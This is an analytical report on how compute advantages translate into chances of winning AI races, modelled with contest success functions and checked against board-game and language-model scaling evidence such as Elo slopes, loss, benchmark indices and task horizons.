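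Heavy tails make a larger difference. Under Cauchy noise, a laboratory with a hundred times its rival's compute still loses 8 percent of the time. Such tails may be relevant to AI. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) points out that innovation consists of rare breakthroughs among many failed attempts, which produces heavy tails in the value and quality of inventions. The paper also notes that studies of real tournaments treat noise as a nuisance and don't try to estimate its distribution.

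### Noise that multiplies output

A heavy tail in the value of inventions doesn't necessarily mean a heavy tail in the shocks that are added to q(x). Luck might multiply what a laboratory produces, so that a good idea doubles the output of a large project as well as a small one. Let output be

Yᵢ = b·xᵢ^β·θᵢ

where θᵢ is a positive random shock and the larger output wins. Output follows a power law in compute, which might seem to rule out the ratio form. With the right distribution for θ, however, the contest is exactly Tullock's.

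Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, identified that distribution for the case where output is simply xᵢθᵢ. Hao Jia, who is also the first author of the survey, calls it the inverse exponential distribution, though statisticians know it better as the Fréchet. The shock falls below z with probability

exp(−α·z^(−μ))

where α and μ are positive. The chances of winning are then xᵢ^μ / Σⱼ xⱼ^μ, which is the ratio form with r = μ. With more than two contestants the converse also holds, so multiplicative shocks give the ratio form only if they follow this distribution.

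Taking logarithms shows why. The logarithm of the shock falls below w with probability exp(−α·exp(−μw)), which is a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/μ. (The constant α only shifts everyone's luck by the same amount.) The logarithm of output is

ln Yᵢ = ln b + β·ln xᵢ + ln θᵢ

which is a logarithmic returns curve plus Gumbel noise. From the earlier formula r = a/s, with a = β and s = 1/μ, the exponent is r = βμ. Fu and Lu (2007), in *Unifying Contests*, build their model the same way, by adding extreme-value noise to the logarithm of output, and note that this is equivalent to multiplying output by noise.

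For example, if output grows with the square root of compute and μ = 2, then r is 1, and the side with twice the compute wins 67 percent of the time at every scale. When luck was added to a square-root curve instead, that side was almost certain to win at 200 units against 100.

The parameter μ describes how rare great successes are. For large shocks, one that is ten times larger is about 10^μ times less likely. (Jia and colleagues write that the distribution has neither a mean nor a variance, but it has a mean when μ is above 1 and a variance when μ is above 2.)

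With only two laboratories, other shocks also produce the ratio form. Hirshleifer and Riley had earlier obtained it with r = 1 from shocks that follow the ordinary exponential distribution. Their result does not hold for three laboratories. With budgets of 2, 1 and 1, the ratio form gives the largest laboratory a 50 percent chance of winning, while exponential shocks give it 53.3 percent.

Kirkegaard (2020), in *Microfounded Contest Design*, describes a contest success function as a reduced form, meaning what remains after averaging over all possible performances. He adds that it is unclear which distribution of performance is most reasonable, and that this probably depends on the application.

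### The scale on which luck is additive

Taking logarithms of both outputs doesn't change the winner, because the larger number stays larger. So additive and multiplicative noise can describe the same race on two different scales. In the general formula, q(x) is capability measured on the scale where luck has the same spread at every level of compute. If luck multiplies output, that scale is the logarithm of output.

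The size of the lead, and so the choice of capability scale, matters only when chance can overturn the lead. Without luck, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a winner-take-all reward goes to the front-runner even if its advantage is infinitesimal, and any measure that ranks the competitors in the same order would give the same winner.

They mainly examine how much the choice of metric affects whether AI models seem to converge. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One wants a higher success rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, on tasks of fixed length, and the other wants the agent to complete longer tasks at a fixed error rate. A cheap model eventually comes close to an expensive one on the first measure, but the expensive model can stay ahead indefinitely on the second.

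The relevant measure of capability in a contest is the one to which luck is added. If luck shifts the success rate by a few percentage points, two models with success rates near 100 percent have almost equal chances of winning. If luck instead multiplies the length of task a model can handle by some factor, a model that handles tasks ten times as long keeps its advantage.

### Two meanings of "power law"

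The scale also matters when researchers report a power law in compute, because a power law gives the ratio form when it is in Bradley-Terry strength but not when it is in capability. Research on games usually reports power laws in strength. Neumann and Gros (2022) remark in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that researchers have sometimes overlooked these power laws because they look like logarithms on the Elo scale.

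| What follows a power law | Capability q(x), up to a constant | Contest success function |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry strength, x^α | sα ln x | Ratio form with r = α |
| Output, bx^β, with Fréchet shocks that multiply it | β ln x | Ratio form with r = βμ |
| The additive score, bx^β | bx^β | Neither form |

The first and last rows give very different results over a wide range of compute. If Bradley-Terry strength grows with the square root of compute, going from 1 to 100 units adds 400 Elo points, and so does going from 100 to 10,000. If the additive score grows with the square root of compute and b/s = 1, the first step adds about 1,560 points and the second about 15,600.

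### Noise that grows with compute

Larger projects might also have larger shocks, perhaps because they have more parts that can fail. With normal noise this case is easy to work out. Khakieconomics' *A simple model of choice* (2019) gives the probability that one option beats another when their shocks have different variances. In the notation used here,

p₁ = Φ((q(x₁) − q(x₂)) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Suppose capability grows with the compute budget x as x^β, and the standard deviation of luck grows as x^ν. Multiplying both budgets by t then multiplies the quantity inside Φ by t^(β − ν). As the race gets larger, a given compute ratio therefore becomes more decisive if β > ν and less decisive if β < ν.

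A laboratory's capability may plausibly be the sum of many independent projects of equal size. Capability is then proportional to x, while the standard deviation grows only with √x, because good and bad luck partly cancel across projects. If 2 units beat 1 unit 67 percent of the time, 20 units beat 10 in 91 percent of races, and 200 beat 100 almost always. Capability is linear in x, but the contest is not Hirshleifer's, because a gap of one unit changes the odds less between two large laboratories than between two small ones.

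If luck grows exactly in proportion to capability (ν = β), only the ratio of compute matters, despite the power law, but the results match Tullock's formula poorly at large leads. With linear returns, scaled again so that a laboratory with a two-to-one lead wins 67 percent of the time, a tenfold lead raises its chance to only 81 percent, and no lead can raise it above about 83 percent. This limit exists because normally distributed shocks proportional to capability sometimes push a laboratory's performance below zero, where even a rival with no compute can beat it.

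### What win records can identify

Suppose researchers have the results of many matches between AI systems and know the compute behind each system. If the noise is logistic, they can calculate (q(x₁) − q(x₂))/s for every pair from the observed odds, and so recover the whole returns curve in units of s, up to an added constant. They can't recover q and s separately, because the odds depend only on their ratio. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for a statistical program, describes the same limitation in data on consumers' choices.

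In principle, the data could also show what kind of noise there is. If system A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A beats C 80 percent of the time under logistic noise and 80.6 percent under normal noise. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, prove that in contests with a continuum of participants, the chances of winning determine the distribution of additive noise up to a shift. Their result requires that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves the chances unchanged. Compute meets that condition only if returns are linear, so for any other curve a researcher must first find a scale that does.

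The results must also include some upsets. Jia and colleagues describe the Ford condition, which requires that, for any division of the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. If the system with more compute wins every match, the fit keeps improving as r increases, so r has no finite estimate. Researchers therefore need chains of closely matched systems rather than matches between very unequal ones.

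A single number per system may not be enough to describe the results. The chess program CHSM8-Player-Base had a rating of 1890 from games against the engine Stockfish, below two rivals at 2001 and 2021. Those ratings predict that it would score about 35 and 32 percent against them, but *CHSM8* (2026) reports 57.5 and 56.1 percent. The choice of opponents also changes the size of the rating gaps. The strongest program in the comparison was 1,119 points ahead of Player-Base when ratings came only from games against Stockfish, but 668 points ahead in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the games. If those two programs were points on a compute curve, the second method would give an exponent 40 percent smaller.

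Data from real races would have further problems. Outsiders can only estimate a laboratory's compute, and random errors in those estimates make r look too small. If the errors in the logarithm of the compute ratio vary as much as the true values do, the estimate of r will be roughly half its true value. Spending may also respond to the state of the race. Jia and colleagues describe a study of basketball in which Jia dropped games where one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players once a game is decided. A laboratory that has fallen far behind may also stop buying compute, in which case its low spending would be partly a result of losing. Matches between finished systems avoid this problem because the systems' training compute is fixed before play begins.

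### The equal-ratio test

The most direct test of whether only the compute ratio matters is to compare pairs of systems with the same ratio at different scales, such as 2 units against 1, 20 against 10 and 200 against 100. If returns are logarithmic and the noise doesn't change, the larger system wins equally often in each pair. A win rate that rises with scale points to λ above zero, and one that falls points to λ below zero. The test doesn't require knowing the shape of the noise or measuring capability.

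Estimating λ requires an assumption about the noise, but the choice between logistic and normal makes little difference. Suppose a two-to-one lead wins 67 percent of matches at one scale and 75 percent at a hundred times that scale. Under logistic noise, the log-odds rise by a factor of 1.585, which equals 100^λ, so λ is 0.10. Under normal noise, λ is 0.097. About 470 matches at each scale would usually be enough to detect the change.

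A similar test for the difference form holds the gap fixed instead, comparing 2 against 1 with 12 against 11. In both tests, a change in the win rate could come from the returns curve or from noise that varies with scale, and the results alone aren't enough to tell which. The source of the change doesn't matter for predicting the odds at the scales in the data.

A contest can pass the equal-ratio test without following Tullock's formula. The probit contest with logarithmic returns does, as do the contest with noise proportional to capability and the partly random lottery that Balart and colleagues studied. Tullock's formula also requires the odds for a four-to-one lead to be the square of the odds for a two-to-one lead. On this second test, logistic and normal noise differ so little that telling them apart would take about 40,000 matches. Two chess programs can play that many games, but nobody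 will ever observe that many AI races.

### From matches to races

An exponent measured in matches doesn't carry over to a race, because r = a/s and the luck in a race is different. In a match, s reflects things like which opening the players happen to choose. In a race, one laboratory may make a research breakthrough, another may lose months to a failed training run, and customers may prefer the weaker product. If this luck makes s three times as large and the returns curve stays the same, an exponent of 1 in matches becomes one third in the race, and a laboratory with twice its rival's compute wins 56 percent of the time instead of 67 percent.

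Only luck that affects the laboratories differently counts as noise in the race. A chip shortage that lowers both laboratories' capabilities by the same amount cancels out, and so does a published algorithm that raises both equally. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a company can keep some of its innovations in algorithms, data or hardware from spreading to rivals. A secret discovery raises only one laboratory's capability, so greater secrecy could make the race noisier.

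The extra luck also changes the shape of the noise. If match luck is logistic and the race adds independent normal shocks with twice its standard deviation, the total is neither logistic nor normal. The local exponent falls from 1 to about 0.4, so a laboratory with a two-to-one lead has a 57 percent chance of winning.

A race can also be less random than a single match. Suppose its winner is the system that wins the best of three matches. If p is the chance of winning one match, the chance of winning the series is

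P = p²(3 − 2p)

In a best-of-three series, the slope of P at p = 1/2 is 6p(1 − p) = 1.5, so a small advantage in one match becomes an advantage 1.5 times as large in the series, and the local exponent is also multiplied by 1.5. In a best-of-seven series, the slope at p = 1/2 is 140/64, or about 2.19. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 for Connect Four, which a best-of-three series would raise to about 0.83 and a best-of-seven series to about 1.2. The multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the number of matches, and is about 8 for a best-of-101 series.

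The chance of winning a series, P, depends only on the chance of winning each match, p, so if p depends only on the ratio of compute, P does too. But a series of Tullock contests isn't a Tullock contest, because no single exponent fits every lead. With r = 1 in each match, the side with twice the compute wins a best-of-three series 74.1 percent of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.51. With ten times the compute, it wins 97.7 percent of the time, which corresponds to 1.62. For very large leads, the exponent approaches 2.

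The calculation assumes that luck is independent from one match to the next. A laboratory that made a lucky discovery before the first match would have the same advantage in all seven, so playing more matches would not even it out.

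## What board-game experiments show

Matches between game-playing programs are the cleanest evidence on the returns curve, because researchers know how much compute went into each program and can make any two of them play thousands of games. Most of this work uses AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead and improves on them, and the network then trains on the improved moves. Conversions from Elo slopes into exponents and odds are this reference's own unless a source is named.

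### Hex

The finding that Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute goes back to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board until one connects their own two sides. Hex can be played on a board of any size, and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave Jones a fixed point for the ratings.

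He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks that ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 matches, half with each colour, and he calculated Elo ratings from the results.

A single agent's rating follows a rough S-curve during training, staying near random play for a while, then climbing, then leveling off. Jones defined the compute frontier as the best rating that any agent reached at each level of compute. On every board, the frontier starts flat at random play, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and goes flat again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, so r is about 1.25.

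That exponent is not accurate to two decimal places. The fitted slope was 510, but when Jones rated agents only by their games against one top agent, it was 600, which would make r 1.5. His rule of thumb that a side with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1, as Neumann and Gros point out. They put the exponent in his data at about 1.3. At r = 1.25, a side with twice the compute wins 70 percent of the time, and a side with ten times the compute wins 95 percent.

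These figures are for training compute, with the same amount of search in every match. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search during play, so if r is 1.25 for training, it is about 1.06 for search. The two exponents add, so a side with twice its opponent's training compute and twice its search would win about 83 percent of the time, as long as neither side is close to a plateau.

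### A contest of random numbers

The two-thirds rule reminded Jones of a toy model, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. As in Baye and Hoppe's patent contest, each player's chance of winning is its share of all the draws, so r is exactly 1 and a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time. The distribution of the numbers doesn't matter as long as ties are impossible, because only their ranking decides the winner.

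Economists had used the same mechanism two decades earlier, in the innovation contest mentioned above. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) examines how a sponsor should select entrants when some firms innovate more cheaply than others. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) slightly generalizes the mechanism so that effort x produces n(x) draws. Setting n(x) = x^r gives the ratio form with any exponent r. On that reading, ten times the compute in Hex produces about 18 times as many draws.

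Jones suggests that an agent might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the side that picks the better strategy wins. He adds that, on his evidence, the match with the toy model may be a coincidence. The toy model also needs new draws in every game, because if an agent drew its numbers only once, during training, the same agent would win every game against a given opponent. This is not a problem for a race between laboratories, which takes place only once and in which each laboratory might draw its numbers only once. The model may therefore fit research contests better than it fits the games that inspired it.

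Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, used the toy model as a baseline for AI agents built on language models. They proved that the best of n independent attempts is worth 400 × log₁₀(n/m) Elo points more than the best of m, so ten times as many attempts add 400 points. They then compared four agents with this baseline on fourteen open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens (units of text that a model processes) per attempt. Several agents gained Elo faster than the baseline at first, but in the pooled results all four were below it by the largest budgets.

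Liu and colleagues think that an agent may commit early to one approach and then only improve within it. They model this with scores that are normally distributed around a level fixed at the start of each attempt. As budgets grow, the probability that an attempt with c times the compute wins approaches one half, whatever c is, so the local exponent falls towards zero. By contrast, in their data on human programmers from seven contests lasting 10 to 14 days, each later doubling of time gained the leading contestants more Elo than the one before. So independent draws give a logarithm, but early commitment can push λ below zero, and learning from earlier attempts can perhaps push it above zero.

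### Connect Four, Pentago and two video games

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They repeated every training run six times with different random seeds and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. Elo again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, up to the level of perfect play. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, which corresponds to a gain of 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that value, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins 59 percent of the time, and one with ten times as much wins 78 percent.

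The exponents for Pentago and Connect Four agree, even though Pentago offers up to 288 moves at a turn and Connect Four at most seven. Both are less than half of the exponent for Hex, and nobody knows why. Neumann and Gros mention the choice of game and the shape of the networks as possible reasons. Jones varied both the depth and width of the networks, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth constant. They also left most training settings at their default values and warn that tuning could change the exponents.

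The experimenters also control some of the luck. Two agents that always choose their best move would play the same game repeatedly, so Neumann and Gros added a little randomness to the choice of moves. More randomness would have shrunk the Elo gaps, which in the notation used here means a higher s and a lower r. The slope therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to returns to compute, so the straightness of the line is more informative than its slope.

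The closest recent replication is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They used a different learning algorithm and two single-player video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the exploration game Craftax. To get win rates without an opponent, they ran every agent on the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The line fitted to Elo predicted larger runs much better than the same kind of line fitted to the average game score.

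| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | r | Wins with 2× compute | Wins with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |
| Toy model | 400 | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% | 78% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 56% | 70% |

Oware, in the last row, is a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Neumann and Gros consider its exponent less reliable than the others because their largest networks did not learn the game properly.

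### Where the straight line ends

Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute only between random and perfect play. On the 9×9 Hex board, these two levels are about 2,000 Elo points apart, so at 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, the rising part covers about four orders of magnitude. On the 3×3 board, it covers only about half an order of magnitude. Two laboratories that both play perfectly have even odds however much compute each has. A player that moves at random on the 9×9 board beats a perfect one in roughly one game in 100,000, so a laboratory with no compute can still win, whereas under Tullock's formula it would be certain to lose.

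It isn't clear whether an AI race has anything like perfect play. In Hex, perfect play takes more compute on harder problems, and each step up in board size, such as from 5×5 to 6×6, multiplies the compute needed by seven. This gives some reason to expect a long straight stretch in a contest over something as open-ended as research, but doesn't guarantee one.

The line also describes the best agents at each level of compute, while the curves of individual networks bend. A laboratory falls off the line if it picks the wrong network size for its budget. For example, the chess system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had stopped improving much after two and a half days of training on eight GPUs. The paper concludes that a substantial improvement would need changes to the recipe, such as a larger model, rather than more training.

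Taking the best agents might also select lucky runs, which would distort the slope if some compute levels had more runs than others. Neumann and Gros checked for this by averaging over their six seeds, and the exponents barely changed. Jones's frontier is the maximum over all his runs, without averaging.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that Elo in Checkers and Oware rises with network size up to a point and then falls. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the decline.

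Their explanation is that in both games, pieces leave the board until few remain, so many different games pass through the same nearly empty positions near the end. Larger networks learned these frequent endings better but got worse at openings, which matter far more for winning. The largest Oware network at first improved on early positions but later lost some of that skill. The evidence is weaker for Checkers, and removing the late positions from the training data does not fix the problem in Oware. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the larger of two networks led at 10¹⁴ FLOP, trailed at 3 × 10¹⁴ and led again at 10¹⁵.

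A laboratory that put all its compute into one oversized network could therefore lose to a smaller rival, which violates the axiom that more effort raises the chance of winning. But a laboratory that tests its systems before entering the race can choose a smaller network. The extra compute then has no effect, and the returns curve flattens instead of falling. In Oware the failed networks were never among the best at their level of compute, and the best agents still followed a straight line.

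### Chess and Go programs since 1990

The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) cautions that the trends from these small games may not hold for games as complex as chess and Go. Historical chess and Go programs provide a partial check. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), by Neil Thompson and colleagues, finds that computing power accounts for at least half of the improvement in each of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, even though one more unit of it has only a tiny effect. According to Fogelson and colleagues, including Thompson, Elo in the historical chess and Go programs also rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

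Computing power in the five fields has grown by 38 to 145 percent a year since 1990. A tenfold increase takes about seven years at the lower rate and less than three at the higher rate. With logarithmic returns, growth at a constant percentage rate adds the same number of Elo points every year.

Historical data can't separate the effect of compute from that of other changes over time. Later programs had better algorithms as well as faster computers, and Thompson and colleagues count the algorithmic changes needed to use more computing power as part of compute's contribution. The slope may therefore overstate what compute would have achieved with the algorithms held fixed. Faster algorithmic progress in later years could also have hidden a downward bend in the returns curve.

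The 2026 chess system avoids this problem for search, because the network stays the same. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 320 points per tenfold increase in search, or r = 0.80. Two ratings can't show whether each tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

### How far the games rule out other curves

None of these studies estimates λ, but their results rule out linear returns. If one tenfold increase in compute added 500 Elo points in Hex, the next would have to add 5,000, more than twice the gap between random and perfect play. The results also rule out square-root returns, under which about 45 of the 2,000 points gained over four orders of magnitude would come from the first tenfold increase and about 1,400 from the last.

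Values of λ closer to zero are harder to exclude. At λ = 0.1, the four steps would add about 340, 430, 540 and 680 points instead of 500 each. A gradual change of that size might not stand out in Jones's data, where the curve flattens at both ends. He reports that a smooth sigmoid fits as well as a straight line with sharp corners. If the sigmoid is a logistic curve, its slope a quarter of the way up is only three quarters of its slope in the middle, so the good fit of the straight line doesn't show that the exponent is constant.

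Comparing boards gives a wider range of compute. Perfect play takes about 118,000 times as much compute on the 9×9 board as on the 3×3 board, and at λ = 0.1 the slope would roughly triple over that range. Jones fitted one slope to all the boards, and fits to the small boards predicted the frontiers on the larger ones well. But a bigger board is a different game with its own a and s, so a change in the game could have offset a change in the exponent.

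The DeepMind experiments test extrapolation within a single game. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit, the agents in both games were about 80 Elo points below the fitted line. From 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, agents whose network size came from the fitted rule gained 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, compared with fitted slopes of 241 and 224. Taken at face value, these gains imply λ of about −0.02 and −0.10. A λ of +0.1 would have produced gains of about 430 and 400.

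This is only weak evidence of flattening, because it rests on ten training runs per game at a single large budget, with settings extrapolated from smaller budgets. Jones has published code and data, as have Neumann and Gros, so anyone could run a better test, the equal-ratio test, on their agents.

The game results so far seem compatible with λ between about −0.1 and 0.05. This range is narrow, but it still matters if compute grows a lot. If r is 1 today and both laboratories scale up their compute a thousandfold, r would fall to 0.5 with λ at −0.1, or rise to 1.4 with λ at 0.05. A laboratory with twice its rival's compute would then win 59 percent of the time in the first case and 73 percent in the second.

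## What language-model scaling curves show

Language models have several measures of strength, whereas board-game programs have one natural measure, their Elo rating. As compute grows, the same language models can follow a saturating curve on one measure, a logarithm on another and a power law on a third. Leaderboards such as LMArena calculate Elo ratings from people's votes on pairs of answers, but the studies that relate language models' performance to compute use loss, benchmark scores or the length of task a model can complete. The returns curve therefore depends on which measure luck is assumed to act on. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

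### Loss

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Because no text is fully predictable, the loss has a floor. The part above the floor, called the reducible loss, falls as a power of training compute:

L(x) = L₁·x^(−α)

where L₁ is the reducible loss at one unit of compute. With the exponents of the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used estimate from 2022, Fogelson and colleagues put the cost of halving the loss at roughly 90 times the compute. That makes α about 0.15.

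If the laboratory with the lower loss wins, apart from luck that adds or subtracts a fixed amount, then q(x) = −L(x). This is the saturating curve with λ = −α, or about −0.15. Its local exponent is

r(x) = α·L(x)/s

so the contest becomes less decisive in proportion to the loss that remains. If r is 1 today and both laboratories increase their compute 90-fold, r falls to 0.5, and a two-to-one lead wins 59 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit The Earth*, argue from diminishing returns of this kind that even companies that scale up exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage. Their argument assumes that models keep predicting text from the same distribution.

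The picture changes if luck alters the loss by a percentage. The natural score is then the negative logarithm of the loss,

−ln L(x) = α ln x − ln L₁

which is a logarithmic returns curve and gives the ratio form with r = α/s. This works only after subtracting the floor. The logarithm of the total loss flattens out too, since the total can never fall below the floor.

### Benchmark accuracy

Customers don't see a model's loss, so a race is more likely to turn on how well the models do their tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and studies find that accuracy rises along a rough S-curve in the logarithm of compute. If g(x) is accuracy and the S-curve is logistic with slope k, accuracy used directly as the score has the local exponent

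r(x) = k·g(x)·(1 − g(x))/s

This rises until accuracy reaches 50 percent and then falls, so no single λ describes the curve. As the laboratories scale up, the race becomes more decisive at first and then less decisive, because both systems eventually answer nearly everything correctly.

The log-odds of accuracy, on the other hand, rise in a straight line with ln x. One kind of contest makes them exactly the right scale. Suppose two systems attempt the same question, make mistakes independently, and move on to new questions of the same difficulty until only one of them is right. The first system's odds of winning are

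p₁/p₂ = g₁(1 − g₂) / (g₂(1 − g₁)) = (x₁/x₂)^k

which is Tullock's ratio form with r = k. Independence is a strong assumption, because models trained on similar text probably fail on many of the same questions. In the extreme case, where the better system solves everything the other one solves, it can never lose, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

The S-curve may also not be logistic. Fogelson and colleagues imagine an answer that takes T tokens, each correct with probability e^(−L), so that the whole answer is correct with probability

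g(x) = e^(−L(x)·T)

This is also an S-curve in log compute, but lopsided. When errors are rare, the error rate is about L·T, so halving it requires halving the loss, which again takes 90 times the compute. The logarithm of 1 over the error rate, which counts the "nines" of reliability, then rises linearly with log compute.

However, the slope of the log-odds of accuracy against ln x falls from 2.6α at 10 percent accuracy to about 1.05α at 90 percent, and then approaches α. On this account, a contest over benchmark questions would approach the ratio form as accuracy rises, with its exponent falling by more than half.

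The account is incomplete, because it implies slower progress than benchmarks show. Going from 10 to 90 percent accuracy would take almost nine orders of magnitude of compute, or about 14 years at the 4.1-fold annual growth cited earlier, but most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Better algorithms and data must explain part of the difference. The tokens in an answer are also far from independent.

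### One scale for many benchmarks

Any single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one index, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that a model with capability C scores

1 / (1 + exp(−m(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and steepness m. An easy benchmark of commonsense reasoning, WinoGrande, sets the units, with D = 0 and m = 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

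The index is a log-odds scale by construction, because the difference in C between two models, multiplied by a benchmark's m, equals the difference in their log-odds on that benchmark. The statistical model that produces the index contains no information about compute or dates, so a linear relationship between the index and log compute would be a finding about the language models.

To estimate the slope, Ho and colleagues compared models within families that share algorithms and training data. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The slopes against ln x were 0.18 for the first LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168. At the average slope, doubling training compute adds 0.12 units, about as much as the best models gained every two and a half months.

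Across all the models with compute estimates, the slope was 0.22, with a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 0.24. Ho and colleagues describe the index as growing linearly with log compute, but they give no R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) and acknowledge that the relationship might not be linear. Four models are enough to estimate a slope for a family but too few to reveal a slight curve.

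The low slope for LLaMA 3.1, the most recent family, may mean that the curve is flattening, or it may come from something particular to how Meta trained those models. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain it, and they trust that estimate less than the others.

A logistic curve relating the index to accuracy fits the scores fairly well, with an R² of 0.864. But a model in which accuracy rises in a straight line between 0 and 100 percent fits just as well, at 0.868. The data therefore support a common scale but don't show that accuracy follows a logistic curve along it.

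If capability on this index decides the race and the line is straight, the result is the ratio form with r = 0.168/s, where s is the scale of luck in the race, in index units. The value of s can't be read from the index. If s is 0.1, r is 1.7 and a two-to-one lead wins 76 percent of the time. If s is 0.3, r is 0.56 and the same lead wins 60 percent of the time.

### The length of task a model can complete

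METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's task horizon, the time a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that, with algorithms held fixed, the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

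Treating the horizon itself as the additive score gives a power law with λ = 0.454, close to the square-root curve, and the race becomes rapidly more decisive with scale. This assumes that luck adds or removes a fixed number of minutes. Ten minutes of luck would greatly change a ten-minute horizon but barely affect a ten-hour one.

It seems more plausible that luck multiplies the horizon. The score is then the logarithm of the horizon, which is linear in log compute, so the contest has the ratio form with r = 0.454/s. This is the same distinction as the earlier one between a power law in capability and one in Bradley-Terry strength. With s = 1, the side with twice the compute wins 58 percent of the time.

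The evidence for the straight line is thin. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They estimated the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for all 30 points gave an R² of 0.906.

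The points level off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, which left the largest models with too little data for their size. After Whitfill and colleagues converted each model's compute to the amount an optimally trained model would have needed, the R² rose to 0.949.

As a robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues also let the curve bend, using the formula that defines the λ family here. The estimate of λ was below zero and the R² rose to 0.972, so the curve explains almost half of the variation that the straight line did not. But they call this evidence weak. It is weaker than evidence from 30 separate models would be, because the same few models supply several points each.

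Even a mild bend in the curve can have large effects. In a model applied to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, compute growth slows after about 2028. Compared with past growth continuing, this slowdown delays a one-week horizon by two years if the line is straight and by seven years if it bends.

The index offers a partial check on the exponent. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, and that each index unit multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. Their average slope then gives a horizon exponent of 0.62, while the slope for LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 0.44, very close to the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. The two papers share models and benchmarks, so the agreement mainly shows that the methods are consistent.

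There is also a theoretical reason to expect a power law. Fogelson and colleagues describe a model in which a task of length n consists of n steps, all of which must succeed. The horizon is then inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so if that error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute. If step errors fall only as fast as loss does, the model predicts a horizon exponent of about 0.15, a third of the measured one. The measured exponent may be higher because language models correct some of their mistakes.

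### When the choice of measure matters

The table compares the measures for a contest in which one side always has twice the other's compute. The noise is logistic, scaled so that the larger side has a two-in-three chance of winning at the start.

| Score on which luck acts | λ | Leader wins at the start | After both scale up 100-fold | After both scale up 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | −0.15 | 67% | 58% | 54% |
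| Benchmark accuracy | Positive, then negative | 67% | Depends on the benchmark | Close to 50% |
| Log loss, capability index or log horizon | About 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Task horizon | 0.45 | 67% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |

Related measures of the same models therefore give predictions ranging from nearly even odds to near certainty. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose a measure based on what people value in a system. In a contest, the source of luck also matters.

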